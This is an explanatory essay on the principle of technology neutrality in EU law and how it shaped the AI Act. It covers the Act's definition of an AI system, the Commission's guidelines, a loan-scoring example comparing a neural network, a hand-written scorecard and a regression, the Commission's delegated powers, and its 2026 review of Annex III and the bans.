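# Technology neutrality in AI regulation and its critics

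## What does technology neutrality mean, and where does it come from?

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should address the effects or functions of technologies without favouring, penalising or prescribing a particular technique. For example, a government that wants to reduce factory soot can cap each chimney's emissions and let the owners decide how to comply, or it can order every owner to install a specific filter. The cap is technology-neutral, while the filter order is a technology-specific rule, meaning one that applies because a named technique or technical property is present. A weakness of the filter order is that even the owner of a newly invented clean-burning furnace would have to buy the filter.

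Regulators were debating performance standards, such as a cap on emissions, and design standards, such as an order to install a filter, before anyone in Brussels used the phrase "technology neutrality". Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, trace the distinction to the American "better regulation" movement of the 1980s. Their case for performance standards is mostly economic. Firms can choose the technology that suits them best, whereas a design standard goes out of date and gives a strong company good reason to lobby for its own product. But they concede that compliance with a performance standard is harder to judge. An owner can see at once whether a required filter is in place, while a small firm facing a cap may have to guess which equipment will meet it, and the regulator has to keep measuring. Where compliance is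 hard to verify and failure would be terrible, as at a nuclear power station, Maxwell and Bourreau allow that a performance standard may be the wrong choice.

### From policy papers to telecoms law

The phrase entered EU lawmaking at the end of the 1990s. In *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, Chris Reed (2007), a professor of electronic commerce law in London, identifies two of its first appearances, in a July 1998 text on protecting minors from undesirable online content and an October 1998 proposal on electronic money. A year later, the Commission's review of communications law set out five principles for regulation. It listed two of them side by side, as if they naturally went together. Regulation should enhance legal certainty, meaning that those bound by a law can tell in advance whether and how it applies to them, and it should "aim to be technologically neutral".

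From then on, almost every EU proposal on information technology used the term, and officials began to describe older laws as technology-neutral too. In 2003 the Commission reported that the 1995 Data Protection Directive had achieved its "ambition to be technology-neutral". But Reed found no trace of the concept in the original 1990 proposal, and a companion proposal on telecoms privacy contained several quite technology-specific provisions.

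The principle became law in the Framework Directive of 2002, which directed national telecoms regulators to make their rules technology-neutral wherever they could. In the standard EU wording, a neutral rule neither imposes a particular type of technology nor discriminates in its favour. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) read the ban on imposing a technology as a limit on the state, under which regulation may influence the market but the market determines which technologies succeed. Until 2002, telephone, cable and mobile networks each had separate rules. The directive put them all under one set of principles because the same services had begun to run over every kind of network.

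The best example of this approach is the directive's definition of an "electronic communications network". *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think-tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), examines what the drafters meant by the term. The drafters had listed various kinds of network to signal that they were excluding none. Apart from those lists, the definition describes a network by its function, as transmission systems and other resources "which permit the conveyance of signals" by electromagnetic means, whatever the information conveyed. It has covered many technologies that arrived after 2002, and lawmakers carried it over into the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018. In 2009 they extended neutrality to radio licences, so that a mobile operator with an old licence for second-generation GSM could, with the regulator's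 permission, run fourth-generation equipment on the same frequencies.

This is a success, though telecoms was probably an easy case, because the function of carrying signals stayed stable and only the equipment kept changing. Neutrality also didn't extend to the remedies. Under the 2002 rules, regulators applied the same competition test to every network but imposed quite different duties on each. Maxwell and Bourreau note that mobile operators ended up largely free of economic regulation at the retail level, while the former fixed-line monopolies carried heavy burdens.

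### Koops puts the slogan to the test

By the mid-2000s the phrase was already common, but few of those who repeated it had asked when it was good advice. *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) examines that question. The chapter, by Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg University in the Netherlands, is part of a book on the "policy one-liners" of information and communications technology (ICT) regulation. It begins with the policy documents that invoke neutrality, works out what the phrase could mean, and then applies it to three areas of law: electronic signatures, the constitutional right to secrecy of communications, and the misuse of devices.

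Electronic signatures illustrate the difficulty. The EU's 1999 directive, which Reed analyses in detail, created two kinds. A simple electronic signature was any data attached to other data as a method of authentication, which potentially covered a scanned signature or a name typed at the foot of an email. An advanced signature had to be uniquely linked to the signatory, identify that person, be created by means under the signatory's sole control, and reveal any later change to the document. If it also had a certificate and a secure signing device that met the directive's requirements, it was treated as equivalent to a handwritten signature. Nearly everyone who made advanced signatures used public-key encryption, but the directive never named that technology, and Reed thought a biometric method could also have qualified. Because the simple category covered almost any method, people who typed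 their names under an email could not be sure they had signed it, and the directive left that question to national law. The advanced category offered much more certainty, but the drafters needed pages of requirements to define it.

The other two areas, constitutional protection of communications and misuse of devices, raise the same problem. If a constitution protects letters, telephone calls and telegrams by name, it is unclear whether email is protected too. One that protects "communications" covers email, but a court then has to decide whether a public post on a website also counts. Misuse of devices concerns tools for breaking into computers or for getting around digital rights management, the technical restrictions that publishers put on films and music. A list of forbidden programs would be out of date within months. A ban based on a tool's purpose lasts longer, but someone testing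 a bank's defences may own the same software as a criminal trying to break in.

From such cases Koops draws a trade-off. Legislators should abstract away from concrete technologies far enough for the law to last, while still giving sufficient legal certainty. Where the balance falls depends on several criteria, among them:

- the goal of the regulation;
- the nature of the technology and how turbulent it is;
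- how urgently people need legal certainty;
- how much scope there is for interpreting the rules.

Drafters have reason to use abstract language when a technology is changing fast. They have reason to be more concrete when people urgently need certainty, for example when firms are deciding whether to trust electronic contracts. Concrete language does less harm where judges are free to extend old words to cover new facts.

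Koops thinks good design can soften the trade-off, and he offers three remedies. The first is multi-level legislation, in which parliament states the general duty in a statute and a lower body supplies the technical detail in an instrument it can replace quickly. The second is open-ended wording, such as the signature directive's "appropriate technical and procedural means", which lets the required technique change without a change to the text. The third is to mix abstract and concrete rules and evaluate them periodically, so that the concrete rules give certainty about today's technology and are checked at set times for whether they are outdated. He also mentions sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless the legislator renews it, and interpreting rules by their purpose.

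The criteria are not weighted, so two competent drafters could apply them to the same bill and disagree. Still, Koops shows that it makes little sense to ask simply whether a law is neutral. One has to ask how abstract the law is, at which level, and who loses certainty as a result.

### Equal treatment, durability and picking winners

In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), Reed found that advocates of technology neutrality use the term in several different senses, and asked whether neutrality is as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie".

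Meyers and colleagues identify three meanings of technology neutrality. The first is equal treatment, which means that technologies that do the same job should face the same rules. The second is durability. A parliament has no time to reopen a statute every six months, so it should write one that can survive technical change. This is close to what officials call future-proofing. The third is that the state should not pick winners, so that customers rather than officials decide which inventions succeed. Ten years earlier, Maxwell and Bourreau had also counted three meanings, but they listed performance standards separately and did not include durability.

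Meyers and colleagues think that all three senses of technology neutrality lead to much the same advice in practice, which is to define things by function, specify outcomes, state principles, leave the details to an expert authority, and tie duties to standards that change over time, such as the "state of the art". That is often right, but the advice differs when a new technology does a job that an older one already did.

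When fibre networks began to replace copper telephone lines, it was unclear whether their owners would have to open them to competitors, as regulators had required of copper networks. Equal treatment is a reason to extend the duty to fibre, since a household uses both lines for the same purposes. Durability is another, because a duty tied to one kind of cable needs new legislation for every new kind. But Maxwell and Bourreau report that several of the former monopolies complained that uncertainty about access duties was holding back their investment in fibre, and a debate followed about whether new networks deserved a "regulatory holiday". The argument for a holiday also appeals to neutrality, on the grounds that the state should not close off a path of innovation, yet a holiday for fibre plainly favours fibre. The companies' financial interest may be a reason to discount their complaint,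 but the conflict would exist without it, and nobody can resolve it by asking which option is neutral.

The promise of durability can at least be checked against history, as Reed did for four EU directives, on data protection, databases, electronic signatures and electronic money. He judged the drafting of all four to be largely technology-neutral, yet they had coped badly with change. He attributed this to what he calls embedded business models, meaning assumptions about who uses a technology and how, which the drafters had built into the law without noticing.

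Reed's clearest example is the Data Protection Directive. It descends from laws passed in the early 1970s in the German state of Hesse and in Sweden, when an organisation with a computer usually had only one, kept its data on tapes or cards in one place, and gave only a few technicians access to them. The directive therefore centres on the "controller", who determines the purposes and means of processing. Reed argues that, read strictly, this definition makes almost every academic in a modern university a controller with a duty to notify the authorities. The limits on transferring data outside the EU also assume that somebody hands over a copy. In the *Lindqvist* case of 2003, the European Court of Justice ruled that putting data on a web page that anyone in the world could read was not such a transfer.

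None of these provisions mentions a technique. They became outdated because the way businesses organised themselves around the technology changed, and neutral wording does not protect against that. Reed attributes this to lawmakers in this field legislating too early. Company and partnership law also embed a business model, but their drafters wrote down arrangements that had already settled. Meyers and colleagues now raise a similar concern about the AI Act. They want neutrality to cover the "value chain" as well, meaning how the law assumes work and responsibility are divided among the companies that build, adapt and use a product.

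### Neutrality as delegation

*Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* (Almada, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the European University Institute, defines technology-neutral regulation as "nothing more—and nothing less" than delegation of the power to determine what the law on certain technologies contains. The legislator leaves it to a regulator, a court, a standards body or a company to decide which technical details matter. Almada offers this definition as a way to reconcile the competing ones. On this definition, critics learn little from counting the technical terms in a statute, and should instead find out who received the power and which legal constraints bind them.

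This fits the 2002 telecoms directive, which lasted partly because national regulators kept deciding, market by market, what it required. It fits Koops's multi-level legislation even better. The chimney cap fits less well. A parliament that writes the cap into the statute as a number hands over the choice of equipment, but it does not obviously hand over any power to say what the law is. So "nothing more" seems too strong for simple numerical limits, and about right for statutes that depend on words like "appropriate". The delegation matters most in those statutes. Elected members seldom vote again on a rule that lasts because officials keep reinterpreting it, and Almada's thesis goes on to map the gaps in competence and legitimacy that the delegation creates in EU law on AI.

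### What the Commission asks of its drafters

In *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, Almada calls the idea a popular slogan of European digital lawmaking and notes that it appears in the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act. It is also official policy, as the European Commission wants EU regulation to be "technology neutral" as well as proportionate, stable and coherent.

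The European Commission's working instructions on neutrality are in Tool #22 of the Better Regulation Toolbox, its manual for officials who prepare legislation. The current edition is dated 1 December 2025, according to the Commission's *Better regulation* page, and Tool #22 is still titled "Research and innovation" in the Commission's list of 69 tools. As the title suggests, officials encounter neutrality mainly as a way to avoid obstructing inventors. The 2023 edition, as Meyers and colleagues quote it, warns that excessively prescriptive and detailed regulation "can create barriers to entry for innovative solutions".

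*Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Commission's research department, describes the tool more fully. Under Tool #22, officials should consider whether a proposal leaves space for new technologies and business models, and whether another instrument would be friendlier to innovation. They should also check for "lock-in", which occurs when a rule prescribes a technology in a way that prevents later ones from competing. The tool recommends designs such as outcome-oriented legislation, experimentation clauses and sunset clauses, but it is guidance that officials don't have to follow.

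Renda and colleagues used AI to help review 219 impact assessments, the studies that the Commission prepares before it proposes a law, from 2020 to 2025, and added nine case studies. Only 40 of the 219 (18%) explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews these assessments, had reported 35% for 2017–2018, and it found innovation-related shortcomings in 54 of the 219. Some form of foresight appeared in 66 (30%), mostly as background; between 15 and 20% used it to shape the baseline or the policy options. Experimentation clauses, pilot schemes or regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) appeared in roughly 10 to 15%.

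These figures measure concepts related to technology neutrality, but the study's summary gives no share for neutral design itself. It reports only that outcome-based regulation, the concept closest to the chimney cap, is present in the sample. An official can also draft a neutral rule without mentioning innovation. The figures still cast doubt on whether Tool #22 works as a routine check on drafting. The instructions may soon change, because the Commission announced a revision of its better regulation guidelines on 28 April 2026. In *EU’s Better Regulation update fails to put science and people back* (2026), the environmental law group ClientEarth called the revision a "missed opportunity" to restore legal certainty.

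### The AI Act in outline

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most ambitious attempt so far to apply these ideas to AI. It regulates AI systems, which the drafters defined chiefly by their ability to infer how to generate outputs. Duties rise with risk. Lawmakers banned a few practices outright, including social scoring. Systems are high-risk if they are used in certain regulated products or in areas listed in Annex III, such as education, law enforcement or migration, and they must meet strict requirements before they go on the market. Chatbots have lighter transparency duties, and most other systems have hardly any duties. A system's tier depends mainly on its intended purpose, the use for which its provider offers it, so similar software may be high-risk when it marks exams and almost unregulated when it sorts holiday photographs. This scheme had no obvious place for a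 model with no single purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, and the Act presumes such risk above a certain amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). The Commission can change that threshold, and certain other parts of the Act, by delegated act, which requires no new legislative procedure and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council vetoes it.

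## How did the principle shape the AI Act's definition of AI?

Meyers and colleagues concede that lawmakers singled out one broad technical field for special supervision by passing the AI Act. This seems at odds with technology neutrality, but the usual answer is that AI is many techniques, and a law can be neutral among them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, calls AI a "fast evolving family of technologies".

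That answer works only if people can tell which systems belong to the family. The Act may impose strict requirements on a system inside the boundary and none on one just outside it, even if their effects are similar. Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More* (2021), an early commentary on the draft, raised the problem of "regulating an unspecified object".

### The 2021 list of techniques

The Commission wrote in its memorandum that the definition aimed to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The definition had two parts. An AI system was software that could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that humans had defined. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from Annex I, which listed three groups:

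- machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that human specialists supply;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The Commission would have been able to amend this list by delegated act, the kind of multi-level legislation that Koops had proposed. But the definition still depended on a list of techniques, so it was technology-specific and looked neutral only because the list was long.

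The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), criticised both parts of the definition in *More Than Meets the AI* (2021). It called the part about outputs "almost meaningless", because that part would exclude only software that no human had designed or that produced nothing. The definition's scope therefore depended on the list, which was too broad because much ordinary software uses some statistics, search or optimisation. The list was also too narrow, because a new kind of technique would have stayed outside the law until the Commission added it.

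### How the OECD wording replaced the list

Governments and campaigners with different aims appealed to neutrality, so the principle did not settle what should replace the list. In comments collected in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Denmark asked for a "technology-neutral" approach in which duties depend on possible harmful effects. The Council, which represents the national governments, nevertheless moved towards a narrower definition centred on machine learning, to give firms more certainty and reduce their burden. Center for Data Innovation's *EU Finally Moving Forward With Machine Learning Act* (2023) welcomed the change. Parliament wanted a uniform and neutral definition that would also cover future systems.

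The solution came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose 2019 definition had already supplied much of the 2021 wording on objectives and outputs. According to Meyers and colleagues, leading jurisdictions then agreed through the OECD on a common definition to avoid regulatory fragmentation, and the EU's legislators followed it closely. The new text named no techniques. Meyers and colleagues give three reasons for this design: it would last, it would not steer technical development, and it would avoid long arguments over whether a given technology was covered.

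Annex I of the adopted Act now lists EU product laws instead of AI techniques. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, moved the machinery regulation from Section A of this annex to Section B, changing how the Act applies to machines (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). This change did not affect the old list of techniques, which never became law.

### Article 3(1), element by element

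The final definition is in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it into seven elements. The last column of the table below is an assessment of how much each one excludes.

| Words of Article 3(1) | Meaning under the guidelines | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers | Procedures that people carry out by hand |
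| "varying levels of autonomy" | Has some independence from human involvement, even if a person types in every input | Fully manual tools |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Can keep learning in use, but need not | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Has goals that developers coded, or that an observer can deduce from its behaviour | Very little |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Uses AI techniques to work out how to produce outputs | Much traditional software |
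| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Produces outputs of these kinds | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Affects objects, data flows or other software | Very little |

Most business software would pass six of these tests, so whether it counts as AI depends almost entirely on the word "infers". In a loose sense, even a pocket calculator infers 4 from 2 + 2. The legislators narrowed the word in Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. They describe inference there as obtaining outputs, and also as a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which mostly happens while developers are building the system. They add that the definition should not cover systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

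Recital 12 also names two groups of techniques that make inference possible, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. These were the first two groups in the old Annex I. The legislators left out the statistical group and moved the other two from the definition to a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties of its own.

Meyers and colleagues regard Article 3(1) as a good example of functional drafting, because it does not matter whether the ability to infer comes from symbolic logic, labelled data or trial and error. The definition does treat these AI techniques alike, but it is less purely functional than the telecoms definition of 2002. Anyone can observe that a network carries signals, but to tell whether software "infers", you have to know where its rules came from, which a person affected by the software usually can't see.

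Expert systems are the hardest case because human specialists write their rules. Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) warned that the Act might cover them, along with search algorithms and decision trees, because the recital's terms for what inference enables ("learning", "reasoning" and "modelling") are all contestable. The European Commission's guidelines include early expert systems for medical diagnosis in the definition because they reason from encoded knowledge, but later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) complains that the guidelines repeat and magnify the recital's contradictions about human-written rules.

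### What the guidelines exclude

The Commission approved the guidelines as a draft in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They exclude four groups of systems:

- **Mathematical optimisation.** The examples include machine learning that speeds up weather simulations or allocates bandwidth on a satellite. The Commission also mentions linear and logistic regression here, two long-established statistical methods.
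- **Basic data processing.** This covers database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards.
- **Classical heuristics.** A chess program that evaluates positions with fixed rules, without learning from data, is outside.
- **Simple prediction.** An example is software that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

The Commission gives different reasons for excluding different groups of systems. It accepts that the optimisation systems can infer, but says they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. It excludes simple predictors because of their performance, even where they technically use machine learning. Article 3(1) does not include a method's age or performance as a test.

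Meyers and colleagues call the Commission's guidelines less technologically neutral than the Act itself. They give no reasons in the footnote where they say this, but the guidelines' exclusions support the claim. The exclusions name particular methods, and the age test favours old techniques over new ones that do the same job. However, the guidelines give a firm with a spreadsheet or a dashboard a fairly clear answer on whether it counts as AI, which Article 3(1) alone does not. Meyers and colleagues leave open whether this clarity justifies the loss of neutrality, and note that the Commission can revise the guidelines regularly.

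The July 2025 text still appears to be current, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows the same definition after the Digital Omnibus took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court does not appear to have ruled on Article 3(1). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies two pending cases, both concerning Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI.

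Both cases come from the Sofia District Court. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes the first, in which a customer with unpaid telephone bills argues that Article 86 covers the company's automatic calculation of fees. The second concerns software that helped an expert write a report for the court. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the judges ask whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be high-risk. An answer might clarify the definition of AI, but the question is mainly about whether an expert's software assists the court.

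### One loan refusal, three systems

AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk under Annex III. Suppose a woman who earns €2,000 a month and has missed two payments on earlier debts asks a bank for a loan. The bank could use any of three programs, and each would refuse her.

The first is a neural network that the bank trained on its past loans. It is plainly an AI system because it learned from data to tell good borrowers from bad ones.

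The second is a scorecard that a loan manager wrote from experience. It gives 40 points for an income above €1,800, deducts 25 for each missed payment, and refuses anyone below 20. The applicant scores −10. The scorecard is outside the Act because a person wrote every rule and the computer only adds up the points. If the manager had encoded the same experience in an expert system that draws inferences from many linked rules, it would probably be included under the guidelines.

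The third is a logistic regression, which learns from the same past loans as the neural network but uses a much simpler formula. It adds up the applicant's facts, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the total *z* into a probability of repayment:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Suppose the past loans yield *z* = 1 + 0.8 × (monthly income in thousands) − 0.9 × (missed payments). For this applicant, *z* is 0.8 and *p* is about 69%. The bank lends only when *p* is above 90%, so it refuses her.

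On the Act's wording, the regression looks like an AI system, because software derived the model from data and nobody chose the weights by hand. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' statement *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) states that logistic regression is within the definition. The European Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, but the relevant sentence is ambiguous. It excludes systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", and a bank that scores a customer is not obviously improving an optimisation method. A bank could cite the guidelines to argue that its regression is excluded, but a cautious bank would assume that it is covered.

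The technical boundary is not firm either. A simple neural network consists of many units that each compute a weighted sum and pass it through a curve, and a logistic regression is in effect a network with one such unit. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, objects that a simple statistical model does not count as AI while a neural network "performing nearly identical computations does". The scorecard's status is also uncertain. If an analyst got its points by rounding the weights from a regression, the card would look the same to the customer, but people alone would no longer have defined the rules.

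Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm's note on the guidelines, suggests that such puzzles may matter little, because the technology needed for high-risk uses will often clearly be AI. That argument fits credit poorly. Data Protection Report points out that regression is common in consumer credit scoring, so the exclusion could take many otherwise high-risk systems out of the Act. The applicant would still have some protection under data protection law. EU Law Radar notes that in *SCHUFA* the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly on" it. That test depends on how much the score influences the lender, so it can apply whichever of the three programs the bank uses.

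### Is the definition too broad or too narrow?

The Center for Data Innovation argued that the law covered too much. In a report that ITIF summarises, it accepts that neutrality allows special rules for novel risks. But it attributes those risks to "uninterpretable" machine learning, whose workings people cannot follow, and concludes that a law covering much other software is not neutral. In a 2023 article, it cited washing machines and Spotify's recommendations as examples of how commonplace AI had become.

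The definition's breadth matters less than these examples suggest, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The Center's proposal to confine the law to opaque machine learning would also be technology-specific, since it would treat a neural network and a rule-based system differently because of the technique they use. The Center compares AI with other software and overlooks this discrimination within AI.

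The Center could still defend a narrower law on grounds other than neutrality. Meyers and colleagues accept a technical criterion where it is a reasonable proxy for risk. Opacity makes an unfair rule harder to find, but it isn't the source of the unfairness. If the loan manager's scorecard deducted points for living in a poor district, anyone at the bank could read the rule, and the bank would still turn the applicant away.

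AlgorithmWatch and Access Now, two digital rights groups, made this kind of argument against the Council's narrower text. In AlgorithmWatch's *EU policy makers*, they point to software, some of it quite simple, that public authorities use to manage welfare payments and unemployment training, and that companies use to score creditworthiness. They argue that the impact on people is what matters, "not the specific type of technology causing the impact". They add that a loophole for simple systems would discourage firms from adopting advanced ones.

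Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, took the same side in a *Wired* essay, *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI* (2022). Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* reports that she warned that limiting the term to "complex" machine learning could leave systems without oversight. She and Meeri Haataja, who runs an AI governance company, developed the point in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation* (2023), which calls for "the simplest, broadest definition possible". They argue that any system that might decide something life-changing should face the same diligence, whether it runs on "Excel macros, large language models, or steam-punk clockwork". Otherwise, they expect firms to avoid the rules by pretending their systems are not intelligent.

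The regression exclusion gives some support to that fear, since a bank can now gain a legal advantage by keeping an older method. But a definition wide enough to include clockwork is no longer a definition of AI, and it would force firms with trivial software to check whether the law applied to them. Bryson has since accepted the compromise, and in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025) she calls the Act "a rock-solid piece of legislation".

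### Doing without the term

If the same duties should apply to macros and neural networks, it is unclear why the law needs the word "AI". Schuett (2019) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, which he revised after the Commission's proposal, that lawmakers should not use the term to set a law's scope. He derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and American legal principles and good legislative practice: it should not cover too much or too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible.

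Schuett judges that existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements, and finds it debatable whether they meet the next two. For instance, a definition based on achieving goals includes a harmless game-playing program but may exclude a driverless car that fails to recognise pedestrians. Flexibility is the only requirement they clearly meet, partly because they are general and technology-neutral. Schuett's assessment predates Article 3(1), but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that Tomić and Štimac criticise the final text on similar grounds, considering it too conceptual for effective regulation in practice.

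Schuett would instead define scope by the main sources of risk. These may be applications (such as facial recognition), capabilities (such as physical interaction with the environment), or technical approaches (such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error). The last kind is technology-specific, so his proposal is not just a call for more neutrality.

The legislators adopted part of this approach. Annex III sorts systems by their use, but only those that meet the definition in Article 3(1), and that definition separates the bank's three programs. A law on automated credit decisions could cover all three regardless of how the bank had built them. But its drafters would have to identify the dangerous uses in advance, and someone would have to update the list when new ones appeared.

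## Can the AI Act keep up with technology without new legislation?

The European Commission can update many of the AI Act's lists by delegated act. Changes to other parts of the Act require new legislation from Parliament and the Council. How well the Act keeps up therefore depends on which parts need changing when a new technology appears.

### What the Commission can change

Article 97 lists the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two powers to the list.

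| Part of the Act | Can the Commission change it by delegated act? |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the existing areas of Annex III | Yes, under Article 7(1) and (3) |
| Conditions that exempt a listed use from high-risk status | Yes, under Article 6(6) and (7) |
| Technical documentation, declarations of conformity and assessment procedures | Yes, under Articles 11(3), 43(5)–(6) and 47(5) |
| Thresholds, criteria and documentation for general-purpose AI models | Yes, under Articles 51(3), 52(4) and 53(5)–(6) |
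| Duties that duplicate equivalent duties in product law | Yes, under Article 2(13), new in 2026 |
| Codes for the kinds of AI that an inspection body may assess | Yes, under Article 30(2), new in 2026 |
| The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) | No |
| The banned practices in Article 5 | No |
| The area headings of Annex III | No |
| The dates on which duties begin | No |

Once the Commission has notified a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either stops the act, but neither can amend it. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. Parliament or the Council can also revoke a delegated power. Most of the powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless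 either institution opposes the renewal.

Atte Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, says that the Commission can update the definition of AI through delegated acts. Article 97 does not support this claim, because the provisions it lists do not include Article 3(1), which contains the definition. The claim would have been roughly right about the 2021 proposal, which let the Commission amend a list of AI techniques, but the final Act dropped both the list and the power to amend it. Legislators would also have had trouble keeping that power, because the treaties let them delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and the definition of AI is essential to a law on AI.

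The Omnibus has since reintroduced a list of techniques for a narrower purpose. The new Annex XIV sorts AI systems by technology, for example into expert systems, machine learning on images and generative AI. National authorities will use its codes to record which systems each inspection body is competent to assess. Specific categories make sense here because a specialist in image recognition may know little about expert systems. A residual code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI" (AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), and the Commission can add codes by delegated act. A gap in this list would do much less harm than a gap in the old one, because Annex XIV does not affect which systems the Act covers.

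### Adding a use to Annex III

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area lists specific uses, and only those uses are high-risk. The essential services area, for instance, covers decisions on public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls.

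Under *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can add or modify a use only if providers intend the systems for use in one of the eight areas and the systems pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from systems already on the list. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider criteria such as the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it processes and how much harm it could do. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) adds that "technological novelty or public concern" is not enough to justify changing the list.

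Annex III does not clearly cover software that ranks applicants for a rented flat, because the software might rank people by references and previous addresses without assessing their creditworthiness. To add it, the Commission would first have to place it in one of the annex's areas. Essential services seems to fit, since Recital 58 of the Act names housing as one. The Commission would then compare the risk with that of the listed uses. A family that every landlord in town refuses on the advice of the same program is arguably at least as badly off as one that cannot get a loan. If the Commission had evidence of such refusals, it could draft a delegated act, consult national experts, notify Parliament and the Council, and wait three months.

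Companion chatbots are much harder to classify. If a provider markets one as a treatment for depression, it is probably a medical device, and product law applies. If one manipulates users into harming themselves, Article 5 may ban it. Apart from such cases, the European Commission found that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed uses. It did not say that they fall outside all eight areas, but paid companionship is not obviously an essential service, and it has nothing to do with policing or border control. Making companion chatbots high-risk would therefore probably require a new area, which only legislators can add. Until then, the provider's main duty under the Act is to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

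Annex III is supposed to classify AI systems by use, but it makes an odd technology-specific distinction between chatbots that recognise emotions, a use it lists under biometrics. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data. A companion chatbot that detects sadness in a user's voice may therefore be high-risk, while one that detects it in the words he types is not, even though both do the same job for the same user.

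### The first yearly review

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to look for such gaps regularly. It must review the uses in Annex III and the bans in Article 5 once a year, but the area headings in Annex III only every four years, with the first review due by 2 August 2028.

For its first yearly report, dated 20 May 2026, the European Commission examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from an OECD database compiled mostly from news coverage. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU law. About 30% warranted closer examination. Two thirds of these were possible candidates for a ban, and the rest probably belonged to an area of Annex III. The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation, and around a fifth of respondents suggested additions to Annex III.

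The Commission proposed no change to the annex, but listed tenant screening, motor insurance, debt collection, companion chatbots and several other uses for monitoring. Most of the member states that responded had said changes would be premature, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and nobody could say from experience what those duties missed.

That is a fair point, but the review had other weaknesses. Its incident data were a year old when it appeared, and the Commission counted respondents who had skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list. The Commission expects better evidence once the high-risk duties apply, but two months after the review, legislators postponed those duties for Annex III by sixteen months. If the Commission waits for experience before using its power, it will probably not use it for some time.

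### The nudification ban

The report did find one potential gap in the bans, for AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude one. Article 5 already banned certain AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, but the European Commission concluded that neither ban applied because the apps "do not manipulate children and victims to engage them in harmful behaviour".

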